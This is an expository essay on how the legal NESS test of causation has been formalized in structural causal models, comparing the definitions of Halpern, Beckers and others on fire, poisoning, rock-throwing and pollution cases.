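# Formalizing the NESS Test of Causation in Structural Causal Models

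## The legal test, the cases it answers and the models used to formalize it

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test is a test of causation from tort law, which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully injure. Under the test, C caused E if C was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for E. Legal scholars developed it for cases where the usual test of causation gives answers that hardly anyone accepts. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to restate it in structural causal models, which are systems of equations for working out how changing one thing would affect others. There are now several restatements, which give different answers in some cases.

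In the standard example, two people each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone was big enough to destroy the house.

Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened had C been different and everything else stayed the same. According to Robertson (2009), a court imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, "changing nothing else", and asks whether the plaintiff would probably have escaped the injury. If two people set fires that burn a house, and either fire would have burned it alone, then neither person caused the loss under this test, because the house would still have burned if only one of them had set a fire.

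In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 1927), sparks from the railway's locomotive started one fire, and another fire of unknown origin came from a different direction. The two joined 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property and destroyed it. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. It reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. The court left open a different result if lightning had started the other fire, or if that fire had been so much larger that it swallowed the railway's.

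The lightning exception must concern who ought to pay rather than causation, because whether a fire burned a building down does not depend on who or what lit it. The exception for a much larger fire is harder to classify. The opinion also contains no test of causation to replace the but-for test; the judges accepted the jury's finding that each fire was a "proximate cause." Other courts have used a phrase as the test. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920), also about merging fires, the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict after the trial court had told the jury to ask whether the railway's fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, complain that such phrases label a conclusion without explaining it. "Element" or "factor" restates the causal question, and "substantial" adds a judgment of importance that belongs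 with responsibility.

Lawyers have also tried to repair the but-for test, and Wright and Puppe review these attempts. One is to describe the injury in more detail. If the injury is "destruction of the house by two fires", each fire is necessary for it. But this description already assumes that both fires were causes, and the same method would turn anything into a cause. For example, if the victim was wearing a hat, including the hat in the description of the injury would make wearing it a cause. Adding only the time of the injury is less objectionable, and it helps when one cause takes effect just before another, but not when fires merge before they reach the house.

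Another repair applies the but-for test to both fires together. If neither fire had occurred, the house would have stood, so the pair was a cause. This doesn't settle whether each fire was a cause. If belonging to a group that passes the test were enough, a passer-by's sneeze would be a cause too, since the group made up of the sneeze and the two fires also passes. The pair would also pass if the first fire had destroyed the house an hour before the second arrived, even though the second would then have burned nothing.

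### The NESS test

The alternative began with H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright developed it in much greater detail in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A 1988 article by Wright helps show what is new in it by distinguishing three strengths of necessity. A condition is strictly necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. It is strongly necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it on this occasion, which is the but-for test. The NESS test requires only weak necessity, which a condition has if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without that condition.

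The first fire belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the house to burn. The others were a house to burn, oxygen, wind in the right direction, fuel along the way, no heavy rain and no fire brigade. Without the first fire, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, so the first fire was a cause. By the same argument, so was the second. The argument for the first fire leaves the second out of the set without supposing that it didn't occur.

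The NESS test resembles John Mackie's INUS condition (1965), which defines a cause as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. According to Wright and Puppe, Mackie used this weak form of necessity only to identify the ingredients of a general causal law and kept the but-for test for particular events, whereas the NESS test applies weak necessity to particular events.

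The informal test depends on the word "sufficient" but does not define it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) illustrates the problem with a version of an example of Wright's. Claire poisons a pot of tea, Pamela drinks it, and Pamela dies. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for the death, and the drinking alone does not, so the test counts the poisoning as a cause. Now suppose that David shoots Pamela just after she drinks, and she dies instantly, before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking still happened, so if they were sufficient in the first case, they seem sufficient in this one too. The test would then count the poisoning as a cause of Pamela's death, even though the gunshot killed her.

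Wright answered that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern doesn't see how this helps. Given the poisoning and the drinking, Pamela will die, because either she is alive when the poison acts and it kills her, or she is already dead. On the most obvious reading of "sufficient", the smaller set therefore guarantees her death just as well as the larger one. If the larger set is required, it is unclear where to stop adding conditions, since it might also need to include that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

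Wright (2011) replies to the first half of this in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*. A set that guarantees the outcome is sufficient in the required sense only if it supplies every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. The law about death by poison requires the victim to be alive when the poison acts. David's shot ensured that Pamela was not, so the poisoning does not count as a cause. That seems to be the right verdict for the right reason. But the test now depends on the causal laws, so applying it requires specifying which laws there are and what their "if" parts contain. Halpern also objects that the notion of a causal law is itself undefined.

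The informal wording also leaves unclear what may go into the set, and Halpern and Dyrkolbotn reach opposite verdicts on similar cases. Halpern discusses another of Wright's cases, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause the injury. Halpern counts the smaller discharge as a cause if the first defendant could have discharged some smaller amount, such as 4 units, but not if that defendant's only options were 15 units or nothing. In Dyrkolbotn's (2017) *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one, and each could have given any percentage of a dose. By Halpern's reasoning, Jane should be a NESS cause of Bob's death. Dyrkolbotn concludes that she isn't, because every sufficient set has to include Julie's dose, which makes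 Jane's superfluous.

The disagreement seems to depend on whether the list may include "Julie gave at least half a dose." That statement is true of someone who gave a whole dose, and when it is on the list, Jane's half is necessary. If the list may include only exact amounts, Jane's half is never necessary. The phrase "necessary element of a sufficient set" doesn't specify which kind of statement is allowed.

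### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes these choices explicit. It lists variables and the values each can take. In the fire case, X1 is 1 if the first fire burns and 0 if it does not, X2 represents the second fire in the same way, and Y is 1 if the house burns down. Exogenous variables stand for background factors whose causes lie outside the model, such as whatever led the two people to start their fires. A particular setting of these variables is called a context. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables.

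For the house the equation is

Y = X1 ∨ X2

where ∨ means "or": Y is 1 if at least one of X1 and X2 is 1. The context makes both of them 1, so Y = 1. (It is usual to leave out the equations for variables like X1 and X2 that the context settles directly.)

The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. The fires determine whether the house burns down, but burning the house down some other way does not light the fires. The models in this literature are nearly always acyclic, meaning that no variable affects itself through other variables. The context then determines the values of all the other variables, and one can find them by solving the equations in order.

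To ask what would have happened otherwise, one makes an intervention: replace a variable's equation with a chosen value and leave all the other equations alone. The notation [X1 ← 0] stands for setting X1 to 0. This is close to what Robertson's court does when it corrects the defendant's conduct and changes nothing else, and it gives the but-for test an exact form. The philosopher Sander Beckers writes it out under the name of counterfactual dependence. In the definition that Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives, E = e depends counterfactually on C = c, in a model M with context u, if

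(M, u) ⊨ C = c ∧ E = e, and for some other value c′ of C, (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′] ¬(E = e).

The sign ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that model and context, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that C = c and E = e both actually happened, and that another value of C would have prevented E = e. For the fires, [X1 ← 0] leaves Y at 1 because X2 is still 1, and [X2 ← 0] leaves it at 1 because X1 is still 1. The house survives only under [X1 ← 0, X2 ← 0]. So the model gives the same mistaken result as the but-for test, that neither fire was a cause.

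Structural causal models make the alternatives to what happened explicit. Wright and Puppe object that but-for questions invite speculation. If a driver had not been going ten miles an hour over the limit, how fast would the car have been going, or would the driver have been playing golf instead? A model does not settle this, but whoever builds it has to list the values each variable can take, and an opponent can challenge that list. Halpern counts this as an advantage. A definition of causation then gives verdicts only relative to a model, and much of the argument in court is about which model fits the facts.

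Halpern argues that explaining causation with causal equations is not circular, because the equations describe the effects of interventions, not what caused what on a given occasion. In the example of the fires, everyone can accept Y = X1 ∨ X2 and still disagree about whether the first fire was a cause.

A second model shows why the choice of variables matters. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

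Suppose we write ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's and BS for the bottle's shattering, and put BS = ST ∨ BT. That is the fire equation with new letters. Any definition that works only from the equations and the actual values must then treat Suzy and Billy exactly as it treats the two fires, and there is no way for it to single out Suzy. The usual model therefore adds SH, for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's rock hitting it:

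- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it. The first row below gives the values in the context where both throw, and the other rows show the effects of the interventions.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
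| ST ← 0, BT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the but-for test, neither throw was a cause, just as neither fire was. But the fires are a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate and each would have been enough. The rocks are a case of preemption, in which one process brings about the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. (Wright and Puppe call these "duplicative" and "preemptive" causation, and use "overdetermination" for both together.) The but-for test is therefore wrong about both fires and about Suzy. It is right about Billy, but only by luck, because it rules out his throw on the ground that Suzy's would have been enough without it, and rules out hers for the same reason.

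The difference in the model is that BH = 0, which means that the process that began with Billy's throw never finished. The fires have no such unfinished step. If we changed the story so that the first fire reached the house well before the second, we would have to add variables for each fire's arrival at a standing house, and the model would then look like the one for the rocks. Halpern concludes that, to argue that one thing and not another was the cause in a case of preemption, we need a variable in the model whose value depends on which of them it was. Lawyers use evidence in much the same way when they point out that a bullet entered from the left to show that A's bullet killed the victim and B's did not.

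### Equations as bundles of causal laws

Beckers reports, from personal communication, that Wright is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and skeptical of attempts to build formal accounts on structural equations. In print, Wright and Puppe quote the torts scholar Leon Green, who held that the but-for question takes "the eye off the ball" because the issue is how the thing that did occur came about, not what would have occurred if things had been different. They add that nobody can answer the but-for question without relying on causal laws, so one might as well use the laws directly. Structural equations do look counterfactual, since their users generally explain them by saying what would happen under interventions.

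Beckers thinks Wright is wrong to reject the models along with the best-known definitions of causation in them. Those definitions, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, do make a cause depend on what would have happened without it, but the equations can be used without the definitions. Pearl, who developed the framework, describes an equation as a law that specifies what value nature would assign to a variable for every combination of values of the others. Wright describes a causal law as a statement, learned from experience, that whenever certain conditions hold, a further condition follows at once, whatever else is the case, and would not follow from fewer of them. Both run in one direction, from cause to effect, so Beckers proposes to read an equation as a set of causal laws. Y = X1 ∨ X2 contains two laws for the burning of the house: if the first fire burns, the house burns down, and if the second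 fire burns, the house burns down. To apply the NESS test, one checks whether the actual facts satisfy the "if" part of one of these laws, which doesn't require asking what would have happened without the first fire.

This seems to answer the charge that equations commit their users to a counterfactual theory. An equation covers combinations of values that never occurred, but so does any law, including Wright's. An equation also leaves out most of the conditions a full law would mention, such as the oxygen, but this matters little. Beckers concedes the omission and notes that Wright says the same about the causal statements people ordinarily use.

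A harder problem is that an equation does not show which separate laws it combines. The equation E = (C ∧ B) ∨ (¬C ∧ A), which Beckers uses for another purpose, can describe a lamp with two batteries, A and B, and a selector C that connects the lamp to B when C = 1 and to A when C = 0. Both batteries are charged, the selector is on B, and the lamp is lit. An engineer would write down two laws: the lamp lights if the selector is on B and B is charged, and it lights if the selector is on A and A is charged. But the equation also implies that the lamp lights if both batteries are charged, wherever the selector is. Neither battery's charge is enough for that without the other's, so this third statement fits Wright's description of a causal law as well as the first two do. If it is a law, then the charge in battery A, which is connected to nothing, is a necessary element of a sufficient set and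 therefore a cause of the light.

The tradition Wright works in can block this with an idea from John Stuart Mill, on whose account of causation Wright and Puppe build. According to them, Mill required genuine laws to belong to the simplest and smallest set of regularities from which everything else follows. The statement about both batteries follows from the other two, so it would not count as a genuine law. But the equation does not include this requirement, since it would be the same function whether there were two laws behind it or three.

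## What makes a set of conditions sufficient

An equation gives the value of an outcome for every complete combination of inputs, but the NESS test uses sets of conditions that leave some inputs unspecified. For example, a set containing only "the first fire burned" doesn't specify whether the second fire burned. Deciding whether that set is sufficient for the loss of the house requires a rule for the variables it omits. They could keep their actual values, follow their equations, or take any values. Most of the differences between the formal versions of the test come from this choice.

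### Logical, lawful and causal sufficiency

Pearl shares the intuition behind the NESS test but objects to how its supporters state it. In a passage that Beckers quotes, he says that researchers in many fields hold the same intuition, but that "the language of logical necessity and sufficiency is inadequate" for spelling it out.

One statement is logically sufficient for another if asserting the first and denying the second would be a contradiction. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) give the example that "the book is yellow and rectangular" is logically sufficient for "the book is yellow". No fire is sufficient for a burned house in this sense, because a fire can leave a house standing without contradiction. The obvious repair is to add the laws of nature. Fumerton and Kress define X as lawfully sufficient for Y if X and some laws together entail Y, but neither X nor the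 laws alone do.

Lawful sufficiency does not depend on the direction of causation. Fires occur only where there is oxygen, so a fire is lawfully sufficient for the presence of oxygen, but fires don't cause oxygen. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are lawfully sufficient for the height of the pole. In the right conditions, a sudden fall in the barometer is lawfully sufficient for a storm.

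Fumerton and Kress also show that anything can be made to count as a cause by using the word "or". Suppose that N is true and sufficient for a fire in the basement, and that the owner of the house is wearing a blue shirt. The statement "either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt, or N" is then true, because N is true. This statement alone does not entail the fire, but together with the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt, it entails N and therefore the fire, so the shirt counts as a necessary element of a sufficient set.

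Wright requires causal sufficiency. In Beckers's summary of Wright's 2011 distinction, an outcome follows lawfully from a condition if a series of logical implications leads from the condition to the outcome. It follows causally only if each step is an instance of a causal law, which runs from cause to effect. Fumerton and Kress had read most of Wright's earlier statements as being about lawful sufficiency, though Wright told them in conversation in 2000 that the test needed causal sufficiency. They agree that the test can't handle preemption without it. For example, Claire's poisoned tea and the laws of physiology entail that Pamela will soon be dead, whether or not David shoots her first.

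But they think this rescue risks circularity. If the test relies on a special kind of sufficiency that we can understand only by already understanding causation, it does not explain causation.

This is a fair objection to any attempt to define causation without using causal notions. Structural models don't provide such a definition, since they take the general laws as given.

Interventions give the models the direction that lawful sufficiency lacks. Suppose a drop in air pressure is the only input to the equations for the barometer and the storm. Setting the barometer to "falling" replaces its equation but leaves the pressure alone, so in a context with steady pressure there is no storm. The blue shirt fails for a similar reason. The sets in these definitions contain only statements that a variable has a certain value, so "either no blue shirt, or N" cannot be a member. A modeler could add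 a variable for that statement, but setting it to "true" would not bring about N, because the added variable is an effect of N in the model.

Pearl's own first step towards a formal version is a notion called sustenance. Its sufficiency condition, as Beckers (2021) presents it in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, divides the other variables into two groups. Those in a chosen group W may take any values, and the rest follow their equations. In the actual context u, setting X to x must yield the outcome for every setting w of W:

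(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w] E = e, for every w.

This already works for the fires. If W contains only the second fire, the first fire destroys the house whichever value the second one takes. But Billy's throw also passes the test. If W contains Suzy's throw, the bottle shatters whether or not she throws, because Billy's rock shatters it if hers doesn't. Pearl added to the definition because sustenance is not a sensible definition of causation by itself, but Beckers thinks the additions no longer resemble the NESS test.

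### Two early proposals

One can write the equation for the lamp with two batteries as E = (C ∧ B) ∨ (¬C ∧ A). Each side of the "or" is in effect a law, so perhaps one can read the sufficient sets directly from the equation.

According to Beckers, Baldwin and Neufeld proposed a definition of this sort in 2004 whose results depend on how the equation is written. Beckers tests it on E = A ∧ B in a context where A and B are both 0, so E is 0 too. Each zero is enough to make E zero, so both should be causes under the NESS test, but neither is a cause under Baldwin and Neufeld's definition. If the equation is rewritten as ¬E = ¬A ∨ ¬B, both zeros become causes under their definition, even though E has the same value as before for every combination of A and B.

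The objection seems decisive. Nothing about the world changes when someone rewrites an equation, and Beckers finds no sign that Wright thinks the wording of a law matters in this way. The same trouble arises for the fires. Y = X1 ∨ X2 is equivalent to

Y = (X1 ∧ X2) ∨ (X1 ∧ ¬X2) ∨ (¬X1 ∧ X2),

and anyone who took these three conjunctions to be the laws would conclude that no law connects the first fire alone to the loss of the house.

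Halpern and Beckers disagree somewhat about what Baldwin and Neufeld meant to claim. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, notes that in 2003 they said causal models could formalize the NESS test but only worked through examples, and reads the 2004 paper as apparently withdrawing the claim. Beckers treats the 2004 paper as the first formal definition. He also objects that it makes causation depend on what would have happened under interventions, which Halpern and Pearl's definitions also do and which Wright refuses to do.

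Reading conjunctions as sufficient causes can sometimes be reasonable. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes a method by VanderWeele and Robins that closely resembles the NESS test and deliberately treats each conjunction as a separate sufficient cause when the variables are yes-or-no. They show that every equation has at least one such representation. The representation is then an extra assumption about the mechanisms, which people can debate openly.

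VanderWeele and Robins also give each conjunction of conditions a random variable that indicates whether the conjunction is sufficient on a given occasion. This may help with another objection from Fumerton and Kress, who say that the NESS test presupposes a deterministic world. If a spark starts a fire only some of the time, no list of ordinary conditions is sufficient for the fire, but a list that includes the random variable can be.

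Halpern's own proposal does not depend on how anyone writes the equations. Let S be a list of facts, each giving the value of one variable. On the simplest version S is sufficient for an outcome φ if

M ⊨ [S]φ,

which means that in every context of the model M, setting the variables in S to the listed values yields φ. All other variables follow their equations.

Halpern uses Wright's poisoning case to show that this is too weak. With the names from the later version, let CP be 1 if Claire poisons the tea, DS be 1 if David shoots, and PD be 1 if Pamela dies, and assume Pamela drinks the tea. Setting CP to 1 yields PD = 1 in every context, with or without the shot. The empty list is not sufficient, since Pamela survives in a context with neither poison nor shot. The poisoning therefore counts as a cause even when David shoots.

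The repair needs one more variable. DAP is 1 if Pamela is still alive when the poison takes effect and then dies of it. Halpern leaves the equations to the reader, but the natural ones are:

- DAP = CP ∧ ¬DS
- PD = DAP ∨ DS

Halpern requires that S remain sufficient whatever other true facts one adds to it, and calls such a set "strongly sufficient". Beckers uses that phrase for something else, so "Halpern-sufficient" is a safer name. When David shoots, DAP is 0. Adding this fact to the poisoning gives [CP ← 1, DAP ← 0], and in a context where David does not shoot, Pamela survives under these settings. The poisoning is therefore not Halpern-sufficient for her death, but David's shot is, because she still dies whatever other true facts one adds to it.

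Halpern's full definition says that X = x is a cause of φ in context u if some set S that contains X = x meets these conditions:

- NT1: everything in S is true in u.
- NT2: S is Halpern-sufficient for φ in u.
- NT3: S without X = x is not Halpern-sufficient for φ in u.
- NT4: X = x is minimal, so no part of it meets the other three conditions.

Halpern proves that a cause under this definition is always a single fact. The definition gives the usual verdicts in the fire and rock examples. Billy's throw is not Halpern-sufficient because, if we add the true fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives in any context where Suzy doesn't throw.

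The definition also settles when to stop adding conditions to the set. If the model has a variable for whether Pamela is immune to the poison, the set linking the poison to her death must include her lack of immunity. Otherwise, her lack of immunity is part of the background. Condition NT1 also matters in the case of the two polluters. The first defendant actually discharged 15 units, so "4 units" cannot go into S, and the second defendant's 13 units are never a necessary element. The smaller discharge is therefore not a cause under this definition, even if the first defendant could have released less. Dyrkolbotn reached the same verdict in the similar case of the half dose, but Halpern later said the opposite about the polluters.

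Halpern questions the phrase "in every context". Suppose officials call off a vote in bad weather, and the weather is part of the context. The weather is fine, A votes for Mr. B, and Mr. B wins. No set of votes guarantees a win in every context, because in some contexts there is no vote, so Mr. B's victory would have no cause. Halpern responds by letting the user choose which contexts to check. A simpler remedy is to add a variable for the weather. "The weather was fine" can then go into S, and A's vote is a cause again. Beckers applies this remedy generally by letting the context affect the model only through variables that copy its values.

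Beckers raises a different objection that this remedy does not meet. A trainee assassin and a supervisor are both waiting for the victim, and the supervisor will shoot if the trainee doesn't:

- Supervisor = ¬Trainee
- Victim = Trainee ∨ Supervisor

Here Victim = 1 means that the victim dies. Suppose the trainee loses nerve and the supervisor shoots. If the supervisor had not shot either, the victim would have lived, so the supervisor's shot passes even the but-for test. But it is not a cause on Halpern's definition. There are only two contexts, one in which the trainee shoots and one in which the supervisor does, and the victim dies in both. The victim still dies in both if we add any of the true facts (the trainee didn't shoot, the supervisor did). The empty list is therefore already Halpern-sufficient, so no fact is necessary to any list and the death has no cause.

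Halpern's proposal counts the supervisor's shot as a cause once the model includes a context in which nobody shoots. One could defend Halpern by saying that the model is too simple without this context if supervisors sometimes fail to turn up. But the verdict would then depend on whether supervisors are reliable, which seems wrong, because the supervisor did shoot and the victim died of it either way. This dependence also fits poorly with Wright's view. Wright and Puppe treat the but-for test as a corollary of the NESS test that works whenever there is no overdetermination or preemption, so a formal NESS test should count everything that passes the but-for test as a cause. In Halpern's defense, the proposal came three years before Wright's clarifications of 2011.

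### Direct, strong and weak sufficiency

Beckers lays out six notions of sufficiency, three for all contexts and three for the actual context. All six treat the listed facts as an intervention and the outcome as its result, but they differ in what they require of the other variables. In the formulas below, X stands for the listed variables (one or several), R for the remaining variables, and r for arbitrary values assigned to R.

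| Notion | Condition in a context u |
|---|---|
| Direct | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, R ← r] E = e for every r, where R contains every variable except E and those in X |
| Strong | For some set N that contains E, and some values n that include E = e: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, R ← r] N = n for every r, where R contains every variable outside X and N |
| Weak | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] E = e |

A set is sufficient across contexts if the condition holds for every context u. For strong sufficiency, N and n must also be the same in every context. A set is "actually" sufficient if the condition holds in the actual context. Weak sufficiency across contexts is the same as Halpern's simplest version, M ⊨ [S]φ.

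Direct sufficiency is close to Wright's wording, in which a causal law applies "regardless of the state of any other conditions". Letting R take every possible value formalizes that phrase. The drawback is that only variables in the outcome's own equation can contribute to sufficiency. In a chain where A = X and Y = A, setting X to 1 is not directly sufficient for Y = 1, because setting A to 0 would break the chain.

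Strong sufficiency was designed for chains like this. X = 1 is directly sufficient for the pair A = 1 and Y = 1, so it is strongly sufficient for Y = 1, with N made up of A and Y. Beckers proves that strong sufficiency always amounts to a series of directly sufficient steps. Here, X = 1 is directly sufficient for A = 1, which is directly sufficient for Y = 1.

The order of strength is:

direct sufficiency ⇒ strong sufficiency ⇒ weak sufficiency.

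Sufficiency can be defined across contexts or within a single context, and each across-contexts notion implies its single-context counterpart. Beckers places Pearl's sustenance condition between strong and weak sufficiency.

In practice there are fewer than six different notions. Direct sufficiency in one context is equivalent to direct sufficiency in all contexts when the outcome's equation mentions only variables inside the model. Beckers's restriction ensures that the equation has this form for any outcome that doesn't simply copy the context. Every input to the equation is then either on the list or free to take any value, so the context makes no difference.

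Within a single context, strong sufficiency also reduces to weak sufficiency. One can choose N to be every variable not on the list, which leaves R empty, so the intervention only has to yield E = e. (The two still differ in Beckers's definitions of causation, which place a further condition on the subsets of N.) That leaves four notions to compare.

### The rocks and the fires

In the rock-throwing model, SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits. The table shows whether each list of conditions is sufficient for the bottle to shatter.

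| List | Direct | Strong, all contexts | Weak, all contexts | Weak, actual context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy throws (ST = 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy throws (BT = 1) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nothing listed | no | no | no | yes |

The last column is all "yes" because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. In the actual context, every list of true facts is weakly sufficient, even the empty list, so removing a fact from a list never makes it insufficient in this sense.

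Requiring weak sufficiency across all contexts makes Billy's throw a cause. If Billy throws, the bottle shatters in every context, because either Suzy throws too and her rock breaks it, or she doesn't and his does. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives in at least one context. His throw therefore appears necessary, whether we test this by removing it from the set of conditions or by changing its value to 0. Beckers regards this result as disqualifying because a definition of causation should at least distinguish the rock that broke the bottle from the one that didn't.

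The mistake is the one Halpern found in the poisoning case. Weak sufficiency allows the unlisted variables to take different values in different contexts, so Billy's throw counts as sufficient for the shattering even though the bottle shatters in one way when Suzy throws and in another when she doesn't. No single causal law leads from his throw to the broken bottle in every context, and weak sufficiency guarantees only that the bottle will break according to some law.

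Weak sufficiency is harmless in the combination used in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024), which pairs it with a test of necessity. A candidate cause passes the test if changing it, while holding a chosen set of other variables at their observed values, would change the outcome. Billy's throw fails because Suzy still throws, her rock still hits, and the bottle breaks with or without him. The necessity test alone therefore excludes him as a cause.

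Direct sufficiency alone rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If both "hit" variables are set to 0, the bottle survives regardless of who throws. Since BH = 1 is false, any directly sufficient list of true facts must therefore include SH = 1, which is directly sufficient by itself.

This excludes Suzy's throw too, at least as a direct cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the same analysis of two assassins, one of whom kills the victim before the other's bullet can arrive. The fatal shot is not a necessary member of any directly sufficient set for the death, because any such set must contain the bullet hitting the victim, which is sufficient by itself. A definition based only on direct sufficiency would therefore not count the shot as a cause of the death. To count it, the definition must allow for a chain of causes, in which the shot causes the hit and the hit causes the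 death. Suzy's throw is connected to the shattering by two steps of this kind, but Billy's is not, because his rock never hit.

For the fires, one step is enough. The equation is Y = X1 ∨ X2. Put only the first fire on the list and let the second take either value:

- [X1 ← 1, X2 ← 1] gives Y = 1.
- [X1 ← 1, X2 ← 0] gives Y = 1.

The first fire is directly sufficient for the loss of the house. The empty set is not directly sufficient, because if neither variable is fixed, both can be 0, and then the house survives. The first fire is therefore a necessary element of the sufficient set that contains only that fire. By the same reasoning, the second fire is a necessary element of its own one-member sufficient set.

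This result differs from that of the but-for test because of the row with X2 ← 0. If the second fire kept its actual value, the house would burn whatever happened to the first, and the first would seem to add nothing. Because the second fire is left off the list, the guarantee cannot depend on its value. The calculation includes a case that never occurred, but any causal law also covers such cases.

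Direct sufficiency also gives the right answers in the two cases where the early proposals failed. With E = A ∧ B and both inputs at 0, A = 0 guarantees E = 0 whatever B is. This result depends only on the function, so rewriting the equation doesn't change it. In the second case, the supervisor's shot guarantees the victim's death whatever the trainee does, but the empty list does not, because both shooters can be set to 0. Halpern's definition never considers this combination because no context of the model produces it.

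The lamp is still a problem because the idle battery A counts as a cause. The two batteries' charges are together directly sufficient for the light, but the charge in B alone is not. Adding variables helps, as it did with the rocks. If the model has separate variables for the current from A and the current from B, and the lamp lights when either is 1, then the current from B is directly sufficient for the light. The current from A is 0, and the charge in A is no longer a necessary element of any set that leads to the light.

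## Necessity within the set and chains of causes

A directly sufficient set can contain facts that contribute nothing. The first fire and the price of tea are together directly sufficient for the loss of the house, since the first fire is sufficient alone. The word "necessary" in the NESS test keeps out the price of tea. Beckers combines the two requirements in the notion of a direct NESS cause. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e, in a model M with context u, if some list of other facts W = w meets three conditions:

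- C = c and W = w are all true in u.
- C = c and W = w together are directly sufficient for E = e.
- W = w without C = c is not directly sufficient for E = e.

The list W = w is called the witness, and it can be empty.

The empty witness works for the first fire, since that fire is directly sufficient for the loss of the house and the empty list is not. If we choose X2 = 1 as the witness instead, the third condition fails, because the second fire is sufficient alone. The first fire still satisfies the definition, which requires only one witness that works.

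Some critics say that leaving the second fire off the list amounts to assuming that it never burned. Wright and Puppe reply that it did burn and still matters, because one has to check that it didn't stop any of the listed conditions from holding. In the model, the requirement that everything on the list be true serves as this check. If the second fire had burned the house down an hour earlier, "the house was standing when the first fire arrived" would be false and could not go on the list.

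### Seven units of pollution

Each fire was enough by itself, but the NESS test also covers causes that are neither enough by themselves nor but-for causes. In a case from Wright's 1985 article, seven defendants each discharged one unit of pollution, and five units were necessary and sufficient for the injury, according to Wikisum's *Wright*, a page of graduate students' reading notes.

Let P1 to P7 be 1 if the corresponding defendant discharged a unit. The equation is

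Injury = 1 if P1 + P2 + … + P7 ≥ 5, and 0 otherwise.

All seven variables are 1. If any one defendant had discharged nothing, the remaining six units would still have been enough, so no discharge is a but-for cause. According to Wright and Puppe, many courts accept a condition as a cause if it was either a but-for cause or sufficient independently of the competing conditions. No discharge meets the second criterion either, because one unit is far from enough.

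P2, P3, P4 and P5 can serve as the witness for P1. With P1 they make five units, so the injury follows whatever P6 and P7 are. Without P1 they make only four, and the injury does not follow if the other three variables are 0. P1 = 1 is therefore a direct NESS cause, and the same argument works for each of the others. The witness must contain exactly four other units, because three plus P1 fall short of five, and five are sufficient without P1. Each defendant has 15 such witnesses, but the test requires only one.

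Wright and Puppe say such cases are not rare, citing a New York pollution case from 1904 and a German case from 1990 about votes. But they disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose one polluter discharges two units and another discharges one, and two units are enough to cause the harm. Wright counts the smaller discharge as a cause by describing the larger one as "at least" one unit. Puppe rejects this description when one of the actual discharges was sufficient by itself.

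Under the formal definition, whether the smaller discharge is a cause depends on how the model divides the pollution into variables. If the model has one variable per polluter, the smaller discharge is not a cause, for the same reason as under Halpern's definition. If it has one variable per unit, all three units are causes, because any two are enough. Wright argues that who supplied which unit cannot matter to causation. This seems right for pollutants that mix in a river, and it is a reason to give each unit its own variable. But the modeler has to make that choice before applying the test.

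### Weak and strong necessity

Each of the seven units was weakly necessary for the injury (necessary to some sufficient set), but none was strongly necessary (necessary in the circumstances). Beckers illustrates the difference with the equation of the lamp with two batteries:

E = (C ∧ B) ∨ (¬C ∧ A), with A = B = C = 1.

The selector is on battery B, both batteries are charged and the lamp is lit. C = 1 and B = 1 are together directly sufficient for the light. B = 1 alone is not, because the lamp would be dark if the selector were on A and A were flat. The selector's position is therefore a direct NESS cause of the light. It is not a but-for cause, because the lamp would still be lit if the selector were on A.

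The strong test fails because C = 0 and A = 1 would also have been sufficient. In Beckers's view, that set is irrelevant to the NESS test because the selector was not on A. The charge in B, by contrast, is necessary in both senses, because the lamp would have been dark with the selector on B and battery B flat.

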